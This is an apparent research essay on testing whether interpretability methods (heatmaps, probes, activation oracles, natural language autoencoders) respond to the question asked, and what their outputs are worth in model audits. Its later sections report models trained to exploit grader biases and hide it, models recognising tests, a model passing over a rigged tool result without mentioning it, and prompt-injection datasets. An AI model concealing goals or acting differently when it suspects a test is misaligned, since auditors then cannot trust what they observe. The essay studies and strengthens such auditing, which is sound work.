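A fixed style can also hide the parts of a description that do change. For models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, nearly every description opened with a label for genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and only some mentioned the subject of the advice. A language model that read the descriptions treated the repeated labels as the main finding. Its reports averaged 2.67 out of 5 with these descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 1.80 when it could only question the models.

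Further training on differences between activations helped more for Qwen2.5-7B than for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right hidden word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on models left out of the training, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the autoencoder still did not find the words it had almost never found before the extra training.

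## How can one test whether a method answers the question it was asked?

Published tests disagree about Grad-CAM. Nielsen and colleagues used seven methods to make heatmaps of one photograph for several target classes, then measured the rank correlation between the map for the true class and the others. They concluded that most of the methods were not class sensitive and that Grad-CAM was the exception. In *CASE*, Grad-CAM failed on three of four networks. Both findings could be right, because the two studies used different pictures, pairs of classes and measures of similarity. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which queries were compared and what reference point was used.

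### A procedure

1. Choose pairs of queries that should have different answers. To check a pair, remove parts of the input one at a time and record how each query's score changes. "Cat" and "dog" are a suitable pair if covering the cat lowers mainly the "cat" logit and covering the dog lowers mainly the "dog" logit.
2. Change only the query. The model, input, layer, baseline, random seed and type of score (logit or probability) all stay the same.
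3. Measure the similarity of the two outputs, using both the raw numbers and the version that people will see.
4. Measure the same similarity for control pairs. Running one query twice with different seeds, or rewording it, shows how similar outputs are when nothing important has changed. Comparing unrelated queries on unrelated inputs shows how similar they are when everything has changed.
5. Report how large the difference is for each kind of pair.

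The two controls give a scale:

(repeat − pair) / (repeat − unrelated)

Here "repeat" is the average similarity for the same query, "pair" for the two queries being tested, and "unrelated" for different queries on different inputs. The result is 0 if changing the query matters no more than rerunning the method, and 1 if it matters as much as changing both the query and the input. The attention maps that Vu and colleagues measured overlapped by about 77% for a reworded question, 28% for a new question and 19.5% for a new image, so the result is 0.85. When only the judging criterion changed, the overlap was about 69%, which would give 0.14 with the same "repeat" and "unrelated" values.

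A p-value can't replace this number, because very different overlaps can all give a tiny p-value. Suppose the overlaps for 700 photographs are centred on 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A Wilcoxon test against a threshold of 50% then gives a p-value below 0.0001, and so would overlaps centred on 5%. Pooling the pairs also hides differences between kinds of pair. Williamson and his co-authors expect maps for "airplane" and "barbell" to differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle", and pooled results can't show whether they do.

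### What counts as a high overlap?

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the top 5% is about 2,509. If the top pixels of two maps were independent and random, the maps would share about 125 of them, or 5%. The 50% threshold in *CASE* is therefore ten times the overlap expected by chance.

The top pixels in real heatmaps aren't spread at random over the whole image. If both maps' top 5% of pixels fall at random within a region that covers a fraction r of the image, their expected overlap is 5%/r. That is 20% for the central quarter of the image and 50% for an object that covers a tenth of it, so two maps that highlight unrelated parts of that object would be right at the threshold. If the object covers half the image, the expected overlap is only 10%, and an overlap of 40% would pass despite being four times that. No fixed threshold suits both photographs, so the procedure needs controls.

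Photographers tend to put objects in the middle. Zhang and colleagues tested a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It landed on the named object 69.5% of the time in the Pascal VOC collection and 27.7% in COCO, whose images often contain several kinds of object.

### Signs, scaling and clipping

People usually process a heatmap before they look at it or compare it with another. Each common step can make different maps look the same or similar maps look different:

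| Step | Maps before | Cosine before | Maps after | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values | (2, −2) and (−2, 2) | −1 | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 1 |
| Rescale each to run from 0 to 1 | (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| Set negatives to zero | (3, −4, 0) and (3, 0, −4) | 0.36 | (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Set negatives to zero | (0.1, −0.1, −5) and (−0.1, 0.1, −5) | 0.998 | (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0) | 0 |

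Rescaling can also hide a difference in strength. Maps of (30, 10) and (0.3, 0.1) become identical, although one class has a hundred times as much evidence as the other.

Keeping the signs can instead exaggerate a change. When Sixt and colleagues randomized a network's last layer, some LRP maps kept their pattern but flipped their sign. A signed comparison would count this as a large change, even though the map highlights the same pixels. They therefore compared each new map with both the original and its inverse and reported the higher similarity. This works for a method that can only flip signs, but it would penalize a correct method on "cat rather than dog" and "dog rather than cat", whose maps should be opposites. Reporting both the signed similarity and the higher of the two avoids having to choose between them.

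### Pointing at the named object

Some tests use images for which the right answer is at least roughly known. In the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, a method makes a heatmap for a named object and scores a hit if the heatmap's highest point lies on that object. If the image has only one object, a method that ignores the name can score perfectly.

A stricter rule is to use photographs with two separate objects, ask about each object by name, and count a photograph only if both answers are right. A method that returns the same map for both names can get half of the questions right, but it never gets both right for the same photograph.

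*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does something similar for training data. It takes one training image that shows a person and a dog, and maps which of its pixels influenced the model's output on a test image. The map highlights the person when the test image is labelled "person", and the dog when it is labelled "dog". These are only examples, but one could test the method more systematically by counting how often both maps are right.

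The result also depends on the scoring rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines a common software version of the rule that counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest value lies on the object, so a uniform map would always score a hit. Methods that score whole regions, such as LIME, can have hundreds or thousands of tied pixels. Choosing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of two such methods.

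*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that compact, centred maps reach the maximum score in the pointing game. It relies instead on an energy version, which measures how much of the attribution falls on the object and removes the problem with ties.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the pointing game as a test of plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotations, so a hit doesn't show that the network used the object. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a classifier for crop diseases, found that SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image) pointed at diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did. But after the final classifier's weights were replaced with random ones, SmoothGrad's maps for 40 images of apple leaves still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The network uses those weights to tell diseases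 apart, so much of SmoothGrad's map probably depends little on which disease the user asks about.

### Grids of photographs

In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) built a harder test from single-object photographs. They joined nine photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid, made a heatmap for each class, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of that class. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores 1/9.

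This test directly measures how much a method's output depends on the question. If a method returns the same map for all nine classes, the map's shares on the nine photographs add up to 1, so the method's average score is exactly 1/9 wherever the map peaks, including at the centre.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 × 2 grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The chance score is 0.25. They added a version in which each photograph has its own copy of the classifier and no connection to the others, so any attribution outside the correct photograph is certainly wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), by the same researchers,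 extended both tests to larger networks and to LRP.

| Method | Layer | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation | Input | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Last convolutional | Good | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional | Good | Highlights both copies of the class |
| LRP, with the z+ rule in most convolutional layers | Any | Good | Nearly perfect |
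| RISE, which hides random parts of the image | Any | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM does well on the ordinary grid partly because it explains only the end of the network, which is an easier task. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well when applied to the same layer. Grad-CAM fails the disconnected grid because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, so it can't distinguish the copy that affects the logit from the one that doesn't.

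Integrated gradients scored poorly at the input, mostly because of noise. On VGG-11, blurring the maps with a window 257 pixels wide raised their score above Grad-CAM's. The unblurred maps already contained the information about the class, but it was spread over positive and negative pixels that nobody could read by eye.

LRP has a reputation for ignoring the class, but the version that scored well here was a composite that used the LRP-ε rule in the fully connected layers. Rao and colleagues explain that the z+ rule in the convolutional layers then preserves the sign of each region's relevance down to the pixels, and the grid score counts only positive attribution. When they gave negative contributions nearly as much weight as positive ones throughout the convolutional layers, the scores at the input were poor.

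Grids are also an easy test, which may explain why Grad-CAM can pass here and fail in *CASE*. Telling an espresso from a baboon in a different corner is much easier than separating the evidence for two likely labels of one photograph. A faithful map can also score low. In a grid with two breeds of dog, covering the second dog changed the logit for the first, so a faithful map should highlight both.

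The grid test is still in use. *How to Probe* (2025) applies it to ImageNet classifiers alongside the energy test and pixel deletion, and *DAVE* (2026) applies grid and energy tests to vision transformers.

The disconnected grid resembles a planted feature, a mark that researchers add to images so that they know what a network should use. Yona and Greenfeld, for example, added rectangles to digits. Such images could also test query sensitivity if each contained two marks and one network were trained to recognize both. Removing each mark would confirm that the network uses it.

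### Two tokens on one prompt

A similar test for token attribution needs one prompt with separate evidence for two possible next words, for example:

"Anna flew to Paris and Ben flew to Tokyo. One of them sent me a postcard from"

One can test a method that scores the words in a prompt by using a prompt that contains both "Paris" and "Tokyo" and ends with "from". Replacing "Paris" with another city should lower the logit of "Paris" much more than that of "Tokyo", and replacing "Tokyo" should lower the logit of "Tokyo" much more than that of "Paris". If both hold, the method passes when it scores "Paris" in the prompt above "Tokyo" when the target is "Paris", and below "Tokyo" when the target is "Tokyo". The word "from" can rank first for both targets, because the test compares only the scores of the two cities.

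A probe's labels are the question it is asked, so retraining it on shuffled labels gives the control distribution. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. If the real probe outperforms all 19 probes trained on shuffled labels, the p-value is 1/20, and reaching 0.01 requires 99 shuffles. The shuffling also has to keep groups together, such as all the activations from one copy of a model.

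A control with shuffled labels shows only that the real labels correspond to something a probe can detect. One would change the question by labeling the same texts by a rival property, such as format instead of purpose, and training a second probe on those labels. Comparing the two probes on texts where the labels disagree would then show whether they detect different things.

### Swapping the activation and the question

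A verbalizer that takes questions has two inputs, so the test needs two activations, two questions and all four combinations. The film reviews from the discussion of activation oracles fit well (1 is negative and in French, 2 is positive and in English). The numbers below are the oracle's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No":

| Oracle | 1: French? | 1: Positive? | 2: French? | 2: Positive? | Correct |
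|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Adds two separate biases | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 3 of 4 |
| Reads both inputs but leans towards "No" | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 | 2 of 4 |

The oracle with separate biases adds 2 for activation 1 and nothing for activation 2, then subtracts 1 for the question about French and 3 for the other. It never uses the activation to answer the question, yet it gets three answers right. The interaction separates the two oracles:

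L(1, French) − L(1, Positive) − L(2, French) + L(2, Positive)

Here L is the number in the table. If an oracle only adds an effect of the activation to an effect of the question, its interaction is 0. The oracle that leans towards "No" has an interaction of 4, although its answers are no better than guesses. A real test would average the interaction over many pairs.

### A swap test on hidden concepts

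*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) ran the half of this test that changes the activation. Its method, Concept Lens, looks for phrases that a model represents internally but hasn't written. For instance, a model asked to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". Concept Lens proposes candidate phrases, computes a vector for each by running the model on a fixed prompt that contains the phrase, and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation.

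The candidates come partly from the text of the prompt, so a sensible phrase near the top might depend little on the activation. Gong and colleagues therefore paired prompts that ask for the same property of different hidden concepts. They pooled the candidates from both prompts, kept every vector fixed, and swapped only the activation for the partner prompt's. The first two columns of figures show how often the right concept ranked in the top ten. The last column shows how often both activations in a pair favoured their own concept over their partner's.

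| Model | Own activation | Partner's activation | Both favoured their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 1.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.2% | 5.3% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3% | 10.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.5% | 7.7% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.0% | 4.2% | 89.7% |

The ranking clearly depends on the activation. If it didn't, the first two columns would be equal and the last would be zero.

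How specific it is to the concept is less clear. Each prompt supplied at most 25 candidates. A method that detected only the general topic could rank all 25 from the right prompt above the rest, in random order. The right concept would then reach the top ten 40% of the time and come first 4% of the time. It actually came first 5% to 13% of the time, so much of the effect could come from the topic. A harder test used 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token. In the three smaller models, both activations favoured their own concept in 19 to 26 of these pairs, against about nine expected by chance.

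Gong and colleagues also kept only pairs in which each prompt's candidates already included its own concept, which left 98 to 204 of the 1,200 pairs, depending on the model. That filter is reasonable for testing the ranking, but the complete method often fails to propose the right phrase.

### Fresh noise would pass

A program that returned new random noise for every query would have an average top-5% overlap of 5% and would easily pass the test in *CASE*. The weight-randomization test has the same weakness, as Binder and colleagues pointed out. Repeating a query exposes this program, but other programs that never use the network are harder to catch:

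| Program | Changing the query | Repeating the query | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid with a repeated class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the same map | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Returns fresh noise | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Returns noise fixed by the class name | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Outlines the named object | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The program that outlines objects fails the last test because it outlines both copies of the class when only one is connected to the logit. It would also fail the weight-randomization test. But passing these tests isn't enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, and Rao and colleagues point out that the disconnected grid can't show whether a map is right within the correct photograph.

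A test of query sensitivity should therefore be paired with a test of faithfulness, preferably one that also changes the query. For example, one can delete the region that the "cat" map highlights, record how far both logits fall, and then do the same with the "dog" map. Suppose the first deletion lowers "cat" by 5 and "dog" by 1, and the second lowers "cat" by 1 and "dog" by 4. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 7. It would be 0 if the two maps were identical, and 0 on average if they were noise. The score that Wahba and colleagues used for words in captions works similarly.

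Deletion tests can also be unreliable. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues compared a version that removes the most important pixels first with one that removes the least important first. On CIFAR-10, the scores varied widely between images, depended on what replaced the missing pixels, and agreed poorly between the two versions. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a faithfulness score based on covering parts of the image was close to zero and couldn't distinguish between the methods.

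For language models, researchers can change the activation instead of deleting input. Gong and colleagues removed one concept's vector from an activation and added the partner concept's vector. The answer to the partner prompt then entered the model's ten most likely next tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random vectors of matched size. So the vectors influence the model's answers, which the swap test alone could not establish.

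## What does such sameness mean for an audit of a model?

Auditors try to find out whether a model has some property, such as a hidden goal. A tool's output is evidence about that property only if the tool produces that output at different rates for models with and without the property. If the rates are equal, the output should not change the auditors' minds, however reassuring or alarming it sounds.

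### What a constant report is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a hidden goal with probability p. A tool returns "no sign of a hidden goal" for a share a of the models that have one and a share b of the models that don't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after such a report is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The tool enters only through the ratio a/b, called the likelihood ratio. When it is 1, the formula gives back p. Here are three tools, with p at 10%:

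| Tool | "No sign" when there is a goal | "No sign" when there is none | 10% after "no sign" | 10% after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always reassuring | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitive | 30% | 95% | 3.4% | 61% |
| Nearly always alarming | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An auditor learns little about a model when a tool that flags nine models in ten flags it, and just as little when a tool that clears nineteen in twenty clears it.

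This happens with real alarms. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) generated a description at every token of transcripts containing attacks on a model's instructions, then used a language model to classify whether each description was about the threat. On Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks written by people, 68% to 86% of positions had descriptions classified as about the threat. In all four models, the rate was lower inside the attack than outside it. Every Tensor Trust prompt instructs the model to protect an access code, and a description of a model calmly obeying that instruction also counts as being about the threat.

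On another collection, OpenPromptInjection, such descriptions were 13 to 66 times as common inside the injected instruction as outside it. If an auditor starts with a 10% chance that a position is inside the injected instruction, finding such a description at that position raises the chance to between 59% and 88%. On Tensor Trust, the same finding would lower the chance slightly.

Low query sensitivity is also a problem when the tool is informative, because repeated answers may not be independent evidence. Two independent "no sign" reports from the sensitive tool lower the probability from 10% to 1.1%, and ten lower it to about one in a million. But if the tool gives the same answer however the auditor words the question, ten answers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability should stay at 3.4%, its value after the first answer.

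### Constant across queries, inputs or models

An interpretability output can stay the same when the query, the input or the model changes. An audit assesses a particular model, so an output that is the same for every model is useless for auditing. Sameness across queries or inputs may be harmless.

| Output | New query | New input | New model | Possible evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation map | Almost the same | Changes | Often changes little | Where the object is |
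| Average activation difference after fine-tuning | Takes no query | Averaged away | Changes | What the fine-tuning taught |
| "This is a safety test", whatever the activation | Same | Same | Same | Nothing |

Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose backward passes gave almost the same picture for any neuron, found a good use for those pictures. They took 4,276 photographs with known object outlines and gave each map to GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its background given a rough guess. Intersection over union is the area that the result and the true outline share, divided by the area that they cover together. These are the results with AlexNet:

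| Starting guess | Pixels labelled correctly | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| Both ReLU conditions, as in Guided Backpropagation | 82.3% | 55.6% |
| DeconvNet | 75.9% | 48.3% |
| The same blurred blob for every photograph | 79.0% | 46.3% |
| Earlier method that learned from outlines and boxes | 84.4% | 57.3% |

Fewer than half of the 445 kinds of object were among the classes AlexNet had learned, so the maps seem to pick out objects in general. They locate the object well but show almost nothing about why the network chose a class. The blob never changes, yet it gets 79% of pixels right, so a score like this needs a constant baseline for comparison. DeconvNet does better than the blob on one measure and worse on the other.

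Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give an example of an output that does not depend on the input but is very informative about the model. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and also added them to the model's activations to see what it would write. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the top words included "cat" and "kitty".

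They gave such results to a language-model agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With five chances to question each model, the agent identified at least the broad topic for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with fifty chances.

Subtracting the original model's activations removes whatever both models would produce on any text, so the original model serves as a control. But much of the method's success may come from how researchers build test models. When every training example shares a topic, the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data removed most of the topic's trace, and ordinary chat training left little or none.

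### Do people notice when an explanation is uninformative?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people an image classifier's prediction with an explanation and asked whether the prediction was correct. They left out the class names so that people had to rely on the explanation. They recruited 50 participants online for each study. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, explain a prediction by matching parts of the image to patches from training images. The last column applies Bayes' theorem to the participants' verdicts, assuming the prediction has a 50% chance of being right.

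| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | 50% after a person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 57% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 58% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 56% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 51% |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions, so their acceptance is almost no evidence that a prediction is correct. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But the study can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations, because some people may accept predictions even without an explanation, and no group was tested that way.

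A harder task avoids that objection. Participants saw explanations for four classes side by side and chose the correct class. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

They also tried to pick the class that the model had predicted. This should be easy with BagNet, which adds up the evidence in each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total, so the reddest map belongs to the predicted class. People found it 50.4% of the time when the prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that BagNet's maps for its most likely classes look similar to people. The maps' totals must differ, since the prediction depends on them, but that doesn't help a user who can't see the difference.

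Professionals may not do much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of 51 studies, found that researchers had studied heatmaps more than any other type of explanation. In the more rigorous studies, heatmaps were associated with greater trust and a greater sense of understanding, but their effect on diagnostic accuracy and on the tendency to accept wrong automated advice was limited or inconclusive. We would expect this pattern if heatmaps looked about equally convincing for right and wrong diagnoses, although it could have other causes.

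Some individual results look much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists went from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy on 912 scans once they could see Grad-CAM maps. But they read each scan without the map first, so a second look alone might have helped as much. A study could separate the effect of the map from that of a second look by giving some readers a second look with no map and others a map computed for a different diagnosis.

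Wrong advice can mislead experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were categories, not heatmaps, so the size of the effect may be different for heatmaps.

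### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words without taking a question, as part of its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases. The most convincing concerns early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language.

In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted mentions of languages in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language that the model was about to use long before the switch, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This count is a good control because a verbalizer that mentioned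 Russian for every activation would have failed it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response. They later found such examples, and that finding holds whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers therefore took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly SAE features affect an output, supported the interpretation about advance calculation but doesn't settle the one about deception.

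Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises trying to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. Each description takes hundreds of tokens to generate, so Anthropic considers it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript or to use the method for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

### Did the model recognize the test?

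Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words. They generated a description at each of 50 random tokens in a response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

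Because the rule flags a transcript on the basis of any one of 50 descriptions, even a small error rate per description can produce many false flags. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 4.9% of transcripts. At 1%, it would flag 39%. The researchers estimated their noise floor from 50 coding transcripts from real use, of which the rule flagged two, or 4%. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is 0.5% to 14%. The rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, but the rates only slightly above 5% could be noise.

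These controls show that flags are more common on tests than in real use. They don't show that the model recognized the tests, because a description of the prompt's format could produce the same difference, as happened with probes for evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried two other manipulations. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic did not raise the rate of flags in any of eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise. But the rewriting also made the prompts look less like tests, so a description of format could explain this result too. Adding an "evaluation" direction to the activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered it. The flags therefore depend on the activation, but a verbalizer that only described the added vector would produce the same result.

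They say that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions mentioned this suspicion. Even the descriptions at tokens right next to such statements did not mention it.

Donnelly and colleagues, who trained a model to mark its answer when it recognizes a test, can compare other tools with a known label. Besides their probes, they tried activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which converts an activation into scores for words. To see what each tool's median AUROC over four benchmarks means for an auditor, assume that scores for marked and unmarked answers follow bell curves of equal width, and set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms:

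| Best version of each tool | Median AUROC | 10% after no alarm | 10% after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.632 | 9.3% | 21% |
| Linear probe | 0.661 | 9.1% | 24% |
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 | 8.5% | 31% |

If one of these tools does not report that the model recognized the test, that is almost no evidence that the model failed to recognize it. The figures also overstate how well the tools perform, since each row uses the version that did best on the same benchmarks. The oracle's best score was still 0.580 with its special training switched off, so the training added little.

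### Finding a goal that researchers planted

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that grades its answers, and to conceal this. An agent won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting those biases. Without access to the training data, agents with natural language autoencoders won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without them won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

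Finding such a goal is impressive, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. Even if an agent never reported such a goal in a model without one, a failed search would lower a 10% probability that the model has the goal only to between 8.6% and 8.9%. A failed search can still turn up odd behavior that a good auditor would pursue. The result also depended on the layer. The outputs of autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but did not mention the grading system.

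The verbalizer could also have supplied the biases itself, because it started as a copy of the misaligned model and had already learned about them. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this.

The study by Torrielli and colleagues avoids this problem because its verbalizers were made for the original models, not for the fine-tuned copies they described. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four base models, training each copy to hide one word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At positions in these prompts, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 4, and the output changes with the model while the text stays fixed, as an audit requires.

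### The result depends on who built the test model

These hidden words came from narrow fine-tuning, which can leave traces everywhere. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They used seven training methods to build 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They made another 96 models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the quirk.

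An activation oracle described the difference between each model and its original on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model then tried to guess the quirk from those descriptions. The last column assumes that the procedure never raises a false alarm, which makes the procedure look better than it is.

| How the models got their quirk | Quirk identified | 10% after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
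| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% | 6.1% |
| Quirk mixed into the model's original preference training | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Distillation from models trained on preferences | 5.6% | 9.5% |

Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Mixing the quirk into the original preference data is the most realistic of the seven methods, and models trained this way were often among the hardest to interpret. Anyone who had tested the oracle only on a model that was easy to interpret would trust a clean result on a realistic one far too much.

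The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the base model and the tool. Adding unrelated data, which had worked well for Minder and colleagues, lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the order of the training data changed the results much less than changing the method did, so the differences between methods aren't just noise.

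Without the original model for comparison, the oracle's scores for the Italian-food models were roughly the same for every training method. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real models have no natural reference model to subtract.

### What an audit report should disclose

A reader needs enough information to estimate both rates in Bayes' theorem. For each tool, the report should give:

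- every query the auditors tried, with its exact wording, including those they dropped
- the layers and token positions they read, how they chose them, and how many outputs it took to raise an alarm
- the output for control queries, such as a reworded question and a question about an unrelated property
- the false-alarm rate on models or conversations without the property, with the number tested
- the detection rate on models known to have the property, how researchers built those models, and how often they show the behavior
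- whether the tool had a reference model
- what independent check supports each finding, and which findings have none

Two audits with the same tool and budget could differ a great deal in what they miss, depending on which positions they read. Torrielli and colleagues found that, on three of four collections, reading descriptions at 5% of positions, chosen only by their place in the conversation, preserved at least 95.8% of the success of reading every position. On two of those three, a random 5% preserved 59% and 76%.

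False-alarm rates measured on small control groups also need error bars. If a tool raises no false alarms on 20 control models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Suppose auditors report that they found no sign of a hidden goal in a model. They also report that the same procedure found the goal in 9 of 30 models trained in several ways to have one, and raised one false alarm on 30 models without one. A reader who had put the chance of a hidden goal at 10% should now lower it to 7.4%. Without the two control results, the reader could not tell whether to change that estimate at all.
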